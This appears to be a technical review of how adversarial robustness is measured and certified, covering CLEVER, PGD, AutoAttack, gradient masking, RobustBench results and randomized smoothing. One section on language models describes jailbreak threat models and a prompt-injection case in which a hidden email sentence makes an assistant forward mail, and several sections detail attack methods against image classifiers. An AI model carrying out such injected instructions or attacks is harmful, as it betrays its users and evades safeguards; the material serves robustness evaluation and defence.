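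CLEVER extends the calculation for the linear classifier. The margin is the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label (3 in the example). Dividing it by the steepest rate at which it can fall, called the Lipschitz constant (5 in L2, 7 in L-infinity), gives a distance within which the label cannot change. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, but a deep network's slope varies from point to point, so the calculation needs the steepest slope anywhere within some radius *R* of the input. Finding that slope exactly is NP-hard, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), so no known method does it efficiently for large networks in general.

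Weng and colleagues estimated the steepest slope from samples. They calculated the slope at 1,024 random points around the image, kept the steepest, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve from extreme value statistics, to the 500 maxima and used its finite upper end as their estimate. This takes about half a million gradient calculations for each image and rival label. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper on a software library for such tests, explains that the score cannot exceed *R* because the estimated slope might not hold beyond that distance.

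A lower limit on the change needed to fool a model should never be larger than a change that has already fooled it. On two of three photograph classifiers, Weng and colleagues found that this held for at least 96% of images. On the third, Inception-v3, the L2 score was larger than the change made by a successful attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the label the attack aimed for. Weng and colleagues replied that the overshoot was fairly small. Webb and colleagues counted such errors among the method's main faults.

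Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round each input value to one of 255 steps per unit. The pictures hardly change and the network is as easy to fool as before. But a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled slope is zero and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. CLEVER is meant only for functions without sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with very steep ramps has almost the same effect. Rounding errors in an ordinary computer can also produce a misleadingly good score without any warning to the tester.

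*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER is for testers who know how the model works. Such a tester can see the staircase and calculate gradients as if it were not there. When the paper tested this on a photograph classifier, the average score for a random target label fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with coarser colours and 0.28 with JPEG compression, so the masking no longer produced a falsely high score. This deals with masking the tester knows about, which Goodfellow had already allowed might be possible, but the score is still an estimate and not a guarantee. Eight years later, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* likewise says that CLEVER works on large networks and often gives close estimates, but provides no formal certificate.

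Other scores are based on the shape of the loss surface, which plots the model's error for each altered version of an input. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, by Yu, Qin and colleagues, plots a closely related surface that shows the margin of the right label instead of the error. It reports a wide plateau around a robust model's inputs and steep slopes around a vulnerable model's inputs. The paper's score is 1 divided by the largest difference between the model's predictions on the original input and on any allowed alteration.

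In one case, Yu and colleagues' score showed that an attack result was misleading. On handwritten digits, a network with defensive distillation (a defence that retrains a network on an earlier network's output probabilities) kept 97.1% accuracy under Projected Gradient Descent but 0% under another attack. It scored 70.5, lower than the 89.8 of an undefended network. In Weng and colleagues' experiments on digits, however, distillation raised the CLEVER score from 0.72 to 0.87 in L2, and they concluded that the defence helped. The two groups used different networks, and a small gain in distance can still leave accuracy at 0% for a fixed ε. Still, a tester with only one of the scores could have been misled.

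Loss-surface scores also have weaknesses. Multiplying the weights and constants of a classifier's last layer by 100 leaves every label the same, but it lowered an uncorrected version of Yu and colleagues' score from 0.96 to 0.012, so they had to add a normalisation step to keep the score stable. CLEVER avoids this problem because the margin and its slope grow together. Yu and colleagues' score is also not fully independent of attacks, because they find the largest difference by following gradients uphill, much as Projected Gradient Descent does. If that search misses the worst alteration, the score is too high.

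Later scores take less computation. *RDI* (2025), which criticises earlier measures based on the decision boundary as inaccurate, compares how tightly a network's internal features cluster within each class and between classes. Calculating this score takes a thirtieth of the time of an evaluation with Projected Gradient Descent. *GREAT Score* (2023) runs the model on pictures from a generative model and covers only L2 changes. The evidence for both includes agreement with attack results. RDI correlates with attack success rates, and GREAT Score ranks models much as RobustBench, a public ranking based on attacks, does. Such a score may be useful for sorting many similar models quickly. Nobody yet knows whether the agreement holds for unfamiliar defences, for which a tester most needs an independent check.

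### Which alterations keep the true label

All the definitions for classifiers assume that every input in the perturbation set should have the same label as the original. Carlini and colleagues explicitly state this as an assumption about small changes. The assumption can fail in either direction.

A small change to an input can alter its true label. For example, a classifier might label photographs of a pressure gauge "safe" or "too high". If the needle is just below the red line, moving it by one pixel can make "too high" the correct answer. A perfect classifier would change its label there, which would count as a failure under the definition. A model that scored 100% on such a test would have to mislabel some of the pictures. To avoid this, the tester can shrink ε, leave out borderline inputs, or have people relabel the altered pictures.

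More often, a large change in distance leaves the content of an image the same. Adding 0.1 to every value in a photograph of a panda leaves it plainly a panda, but the L2 distance is about 39, far beyond the 2.7 of the original attack. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees can also change most of its pixels. A tester can cover such cases by defining a set of transformations instead of a distance, for example all rotations up to 10 degrees. *PRoA* (2022) takes this approach with "functional perturbations" and estimates how often they make a model fail. A perturbation set defined this way has a clear meaning, but it covers only the transformations on the list.

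For a malicious program, closeness to the original hardly matters. As Carlini and colleagues observe, the altered program only has to keep its malicious behaviour while evading the detector. The attacker may rewrite every byte, so a limit on L0 would exclude real attacks. It would also admit useless ones, since changing a single byte can stop the program from running. The right perturbation set is every program that does the same harm, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. In practice, a tester can use changes guaranteed to preserve the program's behaviour, such as adding unused data to the end of the file, or run each altered program in an isolated machine to see if it still works. Both methods cover only part of the true set, and robust accuracy may be higher on that part than on the whole set.

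Text has the same problem, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Adding one word turns "the payment is due" into "the payment is not due", while the ASCII-art prompt changed many characters and kept the meaning. Another model could score how similar two sentences are in meaning, but it would also make mistakes that an attack could exploit. For a spam filter, the tester can at least ask people whether the altered message still contains the same offer.

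### What replaces the perturbation set for language models

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why robustness is defined differently for chatbots than for image models. An image test has to limit how far the altered picture can differ from the original, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot has no original text to stay close to, and a harmful answer is forbidden whatever the prompt was, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

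The definition then needs a set of allowed inputs, a list of forbidden outputs, and a judge (a person, rule or model) that decides whether an output is on the list. A model is robust for a particular forbidden output if no allowed input produces it. This definition doesn't involve a true label or a minimal perturbation. The set of inputs is enormous. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

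Without a distance, the threat model has to limit the attacker in other ways, for instance by the number of queries or by whether they may retrain the model. Allowing retraining would make no sense in a test of an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to be inaccurate. An attacker of a language model, however, may accept damage to its other abilities in exchange for harmful information. Rando and colleagues therefore consider these threat models more permissive than the older ones and harder to compare with each other.

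Some successful attacks also mean very little. If a user types a harmful paragraph and the model repeats it on request, the attack succeeds by the definition above, but the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues find no universal standard for excluding such prompts.

Judging the output also introduces errors. Early tests searched it for set phrases, and many later ones use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues report that many implementations count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when the content is harmless. Human judges have trouble too, since someone without expert knowledge may not be able to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A language model's reported robustness therefore depends on the judge as much as an image classifier's depends on the norm.

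Robustness is easier to define for prompt injection. In the email example, the attacker cannot change the system prompt or the employee's request, so the allowed inputs are all the texts that fit in an email, and the tester can detect a failure with a simple search for the forwarding command. But if the hidden sentence is only an instruction to describe a supplier's late deliveries more kindly, someone has to decide how kind a summary can be before it counts as a failure.

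## Measuring robustness with attacks on classifiers

Robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed alteration of each input, and nobody can check every alteration. Even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has more than 10^1,300 altered versions if each pixel can change by up to 25 of the 256 brightness levels. Carlini and colleagues note that exact robust accuracy is often computable in theory but usually intractable in practice. Testers therefore use attacks to search for alterations that make the model misclassify the input.

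If an attack finds an altered input that the model mislabels, it proves that the model is not robust on that input, because anyone can run the model and see the wrong label. If it finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist among the inputs it did not try. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 50 of those. Its robust accuracy is then at most 40%. A better attack might lower that figure to 15%, but no attack can raise it. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore always an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

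### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common attack of this kind. It works like the panda attack, but in many small steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes one step under an L-infinity limit as:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign( ∇L(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*) ) )

Here *x*ₜ is the altered input after *t* steps and *y* is the true label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input values. The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves an input that has left the perturbation set back into it. A full attack runs as follows:

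1. Start at a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Calculate whether a small increase in each input value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep every pixel between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 20 times or more, then start again from another random point. The attack succeeds if any of these runs produces a wrong label.

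The linear classifier from the previous section answers "yes" when 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ + 1 is above zero. Suppose the attacker may change each input of the point (2, 1) by up to 0.5 and uses steps of 0.125. A random start at (2.3, 0.8) gives a score of 4.7. Each step lowers *x*₁ and raises *x*₂, reducing the score by 0.875. After five steps the point is (1.675, 1.425), and the score of 0.325 still means "yes". The sixth step would move *x*₂ to 1.55, which is over the limit of 1.5, so the projection sets it to 1.5. The score is now −0.35 and the answer is "no".

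Here every starting point leads to the same corner of the square, because the slope is the same everywhere. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, and a run can get stuck on a low one, so the attack is restarted from different points. The size and number of steps matter too. Eight steps of ε/4 can cross the whole allowed range, but 20 steps of ε/100 cover only a fifth of the limit, and the model will look more robust than it is.

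Durgule ran an attack with 20 steps and three restarts on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of clothing. The network labelled 91.61% of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. Under attack with ε = 0.1, it labelled none correctly.

PGD is also the basis of adversarial training, the main way to make a classifier more robust. During training, the developer attacks the current version of the network and then adjusts its parameters θ so that it labels the attacked inputs correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for the θ that minimises the average over the training data of

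max over δ of L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*),

where δ is any allowed change. PGD approximates the maximum, and ordinary training does the minimising.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD can fail on a model that is easy to fool, as it did on the distilled digit classifier in Yu and colleagues' experiments. In 2020 Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to tune. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the four as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack.

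- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops rising, so a badly chosen α can't spoil the test. CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, for models on which cross-entropy gives no useful direction.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another label, instead of the highest loss within ε.
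- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It needs no gradients, so it still works when they are useless.

The second loss is needed because cross-entropy can fail when a classifier's scores are large. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and the correct label's raw score is 3 higher than the other's. Cross-entropy then changes by about 0.05 for each unit of score, which is enough for an attack to follow. If the developer multiplies all scores by 100, every predicted label stays the same, but the lead becomes 300. The slope shrinks to roughly 10 to the power of −130, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit precision. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it is.

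The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) avoids this by dividing the right label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 2 and 1, where the first belongs to the right label, the ratio is 3/4. It is still 3/4 with scores of 500, 200 and 100.

Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found a lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Some testers don't run all four attacks. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was much less effective on the models under test. The paper also uses only a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies are about 0.5 percentage points above the official ones.

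### Combining results input by input

Suppose a classifier labels 100 inputs correctly, and two attacks each break 40 of them. Robust accuracy on these inputs is at most 60% if both attacks break the same 40, but at most 20% if they break entirely different inputs, because only 20 then survive both. Accuracy measured under each attack separately is 60% in either case, so a reader who sees only those two figures can't tell which case applies.

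Under the definition of robustness, a tester must count an input as broken if any attack breaks it, because an attacker can try every method and needs only one to work. The same rule applies to PGD restarts. Averaging over attacks or restarts would measure robustness against an attacker who picks one at random and never tries another.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. This saves time, but a later attack can look weak because the earlier ones have already succeeded on the easy inputs.

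In an example from the software guide for RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models, one model has a robust accuracy of 58% against PGD and 54% against APGD-CE on the same 50 pictures. The difference is only two pictures, and the same model scores 59.53% on the official ranking. A sample of 50 is enough to check that the software runs but far too small to compare models.

### Gradient masking and its signs

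Goodfellow's rounding staircase is an example of gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking and developed an attack for each.

| Type | Cause | Counter-attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shattered gradients | A step without a usable slope, such as rounding, or numerical errors | Run the defence unchanged, but calculate gradients through a smooth substitute |
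| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or the network, so one calculation gives a poor estimate | Average the gradients over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A loop that processes the input many times, like an extremely deep network | Rewrite the input in terms of another variable, so that the attack need not calculate gradients through the loop |

The first counter-attack is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Rounding hardly changes the image, so the attacker treats the staircase's output as equal to its input, but only when calculating gradients. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, and the attack may need more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples.

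Masking is often accidental, so a developer can honestly believe that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so the gradients must be misleading.
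- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success. If the attacker may change every pixel as much as they like, they can replace a cat with a dog, and no classifier should survive that.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random points around an input.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack much more successful.

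The unlimited-budget test is especially useful because the tester knows in advance that the attack should succeed on every picture. If the model still classifies 10% of them correctly, the attack is broken, whatever the defence, and its results at a small ε are not evidence of robustness. Passing all five tests does not rule out masking, though, and Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case.

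### Defences that failed under better attacks

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical proof of robustness. The researchers attacked each defence within the threat model stated in its paper.

Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks reduced four to 0% accuracy, one to 5% and one to 9%. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues count it as partly broken, since its underlying principle gives 0% accuracy and their best attack failed only because of imperfections in the implementation. Some of the seven papers combined their defence with adversarial training, and the figures for those are for the defence alone.

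The other two defences used adversarial training. One kept 15% accuracy at a limit of 0.015. The other, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% at 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks did not invalidate its claims. RobustBench lists a model from Madry and colleagues' paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the result has held up well under later attacks.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen newer defences and found a way around all of them. By then researchers knew about masking, and the designers had tried to attack their own defences using knowledge of how they worked. This result is in one respect more worrying than the 2018 one, because the designers had followed the accepted advice and still missed attacks that worked.

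### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. The attacker asks why existing attacks might fail against it, then modifies them or designs a new one. Running a well-known attack with its default settings is not adaptive, even if the attack is the strongest available, because researchers developed and tuned it on older defences.

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide to evaluation because most proposed defences had quickly turned out to be wrong. It combines a checklist of common errors with general principles, which ask an evaluator to:

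1. State the threat model and stay within it.
2. Assume that the attacker knows the whole defence.
3. Run a range of sufficiently different attacks and tune the settings of each.
4. Work out why the defence might stop these attacks, and build attacks that avoid the obstacle.
5. Try as hard as possible to prove the defence ineffective, even if it is one's own.

The second principle lets a defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

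Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but of "very limited utility". By contrast, RobustBench's maintainers write in their FAQ that adaptive evaluations are "very time-consuming and cannot be standardized", and that AutoAttack can estimate robustness accurately if the ranking restricts which models may enter. RobustBench therefore excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. These restrictions closely match the three types of masking.

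Even with the restrictions, some entries score much better under AutoAttack than under an attack adapted to them. The clearest cases are additions to a network that was already robust. One, MeanSparse, suppresses small deviations of a trained network's internal features from their averages. Another is a block based on a neural ODE, a network that treats its calculation as a differential equation. RobustBench records results for the networks with and without these additions.

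| Addition and dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

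In all four cases AutoAttack shows an improvement of between 1 and 5 points, but the best known attack puts the altered network below the original. Ordinary techniques were enough to show this. The attack on MeanSparse used APGD with BPDA, and the attack on the neural ODE block added examples computed on the original network and transferred to the altered one. The additions probably give no protection, but a buyer who relied on AutoAttack alone would have thought they did.

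Giving attacks more computing time can also lower a model's measured robustness. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, has 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Running APGD-CE with one restart and Square Attack with 30 reduces that to 7.40%. In an adaptive evaluation of a different network with the same defence, robust accuracy was 0.16%.

No fixed suite can replace adaptive attacks, because its designers have to choose the attacks before they see the defence. A new defence may happen to block all of them. Because the suite is public, developers may also adjust a defence until it passes, and end up with a model that resists those four attacks and little else. AutoAttack is still very useful as a minimum test, and only models that withstand it need to be tested with adaptive attacks. The same applies to language models, where the attacker adapts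 the text.

### The RobustBench leaders

CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. RobustBench allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (about 0.016) on ImageNet.

In April 2026, the leading model on CIFAR-10 was a very large network from 2024 by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million additional synthetic pictures. It labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An ordinary network on the same list labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones, reports that the top model on ImageNet is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large image network. Its accuracy is 78.80%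 on unaltered pictures and 62.12% under AutoAttack.

The ImageNet figure may be too high because Bunzel uses only AutoAttack results. On the same basis, Bunzel names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks that model second because of the adapted attack. An adapted attack might well lower the ImageNet score too, since the same MeanSparse operation lost its apparent advantage in all three cases in the table above.

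Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. The best model's robust accuracy is about 30 points higher than the 44.04% that Madry and colleagues' model reached in 2018, but it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the pictures when an attacker makes changes that people would barely notice. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

### What the scores omit

Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than ordinary models do. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison has 99.50% accuracy and mislabels about 50 of the 10,000 test pictures, while the top robust model mislabels 632. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model has 91.00% accuracy, 12.2 points higher than the top robust model. If attacks are rare, these extra errors may harm a deployer more than the attacks would.

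Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of network. When Bunzel compares each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same architecture, the average gap falls from 17.88 points to 8.52. The matched comparison is weaker in the other rankings, and across all four, 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a result for an ordinary model with the same one. *VanillaBench* is also a single-author preprint, and some of its figure captions give reference values that disagree with its tables. The general finding does not depend on these details, because RobustBench itself publishes the robust models' accuracy on unaltered pictures.

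A model's score at one ε is weak evidence of how it will score at a larger one. Durgule adversarially trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack with ε = 0.1 | Attack with ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

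At a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks look almost equally robust. At ε = 0.2, one has lost almost all its robustness and the other very little, a difference that a ranking at 0.1 alone would not have shown.

Other kinds of change are missing as well. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distances. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. The comparison is harsh because it includes strong attacks, but RobustBench may still not rank models correctly for a deployer whose attackers can rotate or blur a picture. Its scores also don't show whether an attack would get past the rest of a product, such as a deployed malware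 scanner.

### How reliable the attacks are

Two testers who name the same attack may have run different versions of it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes AttackBench, a benchmark that covers 102 attacks on nine networks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack gets the same number of queries, counting both the model's predictions and the gradient calculations. AttackBench also records the best adversarial example found during a run, while many libraries return the result of the last step.

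For each input, AttackBench then takes the smallest successful change found by any attack, and it draws a reference curve from these results. An attack scores 100% on a network if its own curve matches the reference, and less the further it falls short. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. *Evaluating the Evaluators* attributes such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The scores measure the quality of the attack, so the same model would look more robust to a tester who used the second library.

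The reference curve is only the best result so far. If all 102 attacks miss an adversarial example, the benchmark misses it too, and an attack with a score near 100% may still fail on an unfamiliar defence. Some of the people who built the benchmark also designed σ-zero, one of the attacks it ranks highest. The difference between two versions of APGD is harder to dispute, because both are versions of the same attack.

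Durgule looked for additional information in the course of an attack by recording every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network. The average loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, even though their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by nearly 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that loss curves can't reliably distinguish networks of very different robustness.

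That conclusion goes too far. The loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the two networks have almost the same robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so one would expect similar curves. A fair test would compare the curves at ε = 0.2. Durgule also reports that the step at which the label first changes separates the networks clearly. This measure partly duplicates robust accuracy, because it counts the pictures that keep their original label through the last step. The preprint has one author and tests one small network design on one dataset, and its firmest result is the table of accuracies above.

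For the network trained with ε = 0.1, the directions of successive gradients agreed closely at the start of the attack, with an average similarity of 0.758 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the network trained with ε = 0.2, the similarity was only 0.198, although this network was more robust. The steadiness of a network's gradients therefore does not prove whether the network is robust or is masking its gradients.

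Gradient masking still occurs. Talluri summarises two studies from 2025. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings. Kassis and colleagues examined diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. Earlier tests had miscalculated the gradients through the generator and tried too few random draws. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors, the robustness collapsed. Talluri also claims that 92% of the configurations flagged by Talluri's own software are correctly identified as masked. That figure comes from a single independent author and doesn't account for masked models that the software fails to flag.

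A tester can check their own attack before using it on a new model by running it on a model with published results. RobustBench offers such models for download, including one with 59.53% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. If that model still classifies 75% of the full test set correctly under the tester's attack, there is a problem with the attack.

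## Certified robustness and what it guarantees

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies in the previous section. A certificate removes this uncertainty for one input at a time, because it is a proof that no alteration within a stated perturbation set changes the model's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and the tester has certified. No future attack can lower it, because each proof covers every alteration in the set.

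### The gap between proof and attack

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a model still classifies 40 of 100 pictures correctly under attack, and a certifier proves that 30 of those are robust. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 40%. For each of the other ten of those 40, either the attack missed an adversarial example or the certifier missed a proof, and the gap alone doesn't show which.

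*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) measures both bounds for pairs of networks with the same design. In each pair, the "teacher" had ordinary adversarial training, and the "student" learned from the teacher's outputs, with an extra training term that made the student easier to certify. All limits are in L-infinity, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

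| Dataset and limit | Network | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
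| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, which leaves about 85 of the 10,000 test pictures undecided. The teacher's could be anywhere from roughly 0% to 41.99%, so it may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. The 0% is a rough estimate based on the certifier failing on the first ten pictures within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ten failures are too few to rule out that it would succeed on a tenth of the rest.

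Robustness and provability are separate properties, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the certificates cover only tiny perturbations.

### Verification by bounding the outputs

A verifier takes a network, an input and a perturbation limit ε, and tries to prove that no perturbation within that limit changes the predicted label. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each input value with the range it can take and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer.

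The linear classifier from earlier outputs "yes" when 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ + 1 is above zero. At the point (2, 1), if each input may change by up to 0.3, *x*₁ is at least 1.7 and *x*₂ is at most 1.3. The lowest possible score is 5.1 − 5.2 + 1 = 0.9, so the output is "yes" for every allowed change.

In a deeper network, IBP does not account for how values depend on each other. Suppose the first layer copies an input *x* into two units, *a* and *b*, and the final score is *a* − *b* + 0.5. The score is always 0.5. But if *x* can be anything from 1 to 2, IBP records only that *a* and *b* are each between 1 and 2, and calculates a lowest score of 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5. Because this lower bound is negative, IBP cannot certify the answer, even though the answer never changes.

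Tighter methods record each value as a function of the input, so their bounds would reflect that *a* and *b* cancel. Another remedy, branch-and-bound, splits the problem into smaller cases. If the verifier divides the range of *x* into quarters, the lowest score in each quarter is 0.25, and the proof succeeds. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Brau and colleagues cite a result by Katz and colleagues that, for common networks, a verifier that always finds either a proof or a counterexample has to solve an NP-complete problem. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote that they knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the values a network calculates on the way to its answer).

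Developers therefore train networks to be easy to verify, usually by adding IBP's worst-case bound to the training loss. Melis and colleagues used this extra term to train their student networks, and at 8/255 it came with a drop of almost 20 points in accuracy on unaltered pictures. As they reduced the term's weight on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose on both unaltered and attacked pictures, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

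Lipschitz networks are designed so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This guarantees a limit on the steepest slope, which CLEVER could only estimate. The L2 certificate is then the margin divided by √2, and computing it takes a single run of the network. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network's margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the Lipschitz network had a certificate of about 0.24.

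### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier without analysing the network. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the label that the base classifier assigns most often.

The certificate follows from a limit on how quickly the vote can change. Suppose the base classifier assigns label A to at least a share *p* of the noisy copies of input *x*, where *p* is above one half. An attacker who changes *x* by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers that meet this condition, the one that loses the most votes for A has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, only the noise in the direction of δ affects the vote, and this noise follows a bell curve.

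Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. In this worst case the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from *x*. The attacker's change brings it closer by the length of δ, so the share of votes for A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as ‖δ‖ is below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64 in L2. A change of length 0.3 could reduce the vote for A from 90% to 75% at worst. Raising *p* to 0.99 increases R to about 1.16. The panda attack had an L2 length of about 2.7, so neither certificate would have covered it.

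When there are several labels, the tester can also use an upper bound *q* on the runner-up's share, which gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)). Setting *q* to 1 − *p* gives the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from these shares alone.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it works for networks far too large for a verifier to handle. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a deployer who runs the base network alone to save time has no guarantee.

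### Sampling, cost and abstention

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on *p* that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and R. Otherwise abstain.

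The 0.1% applies to each input, so up to ten false certificates in 10,000 would be no surprise.

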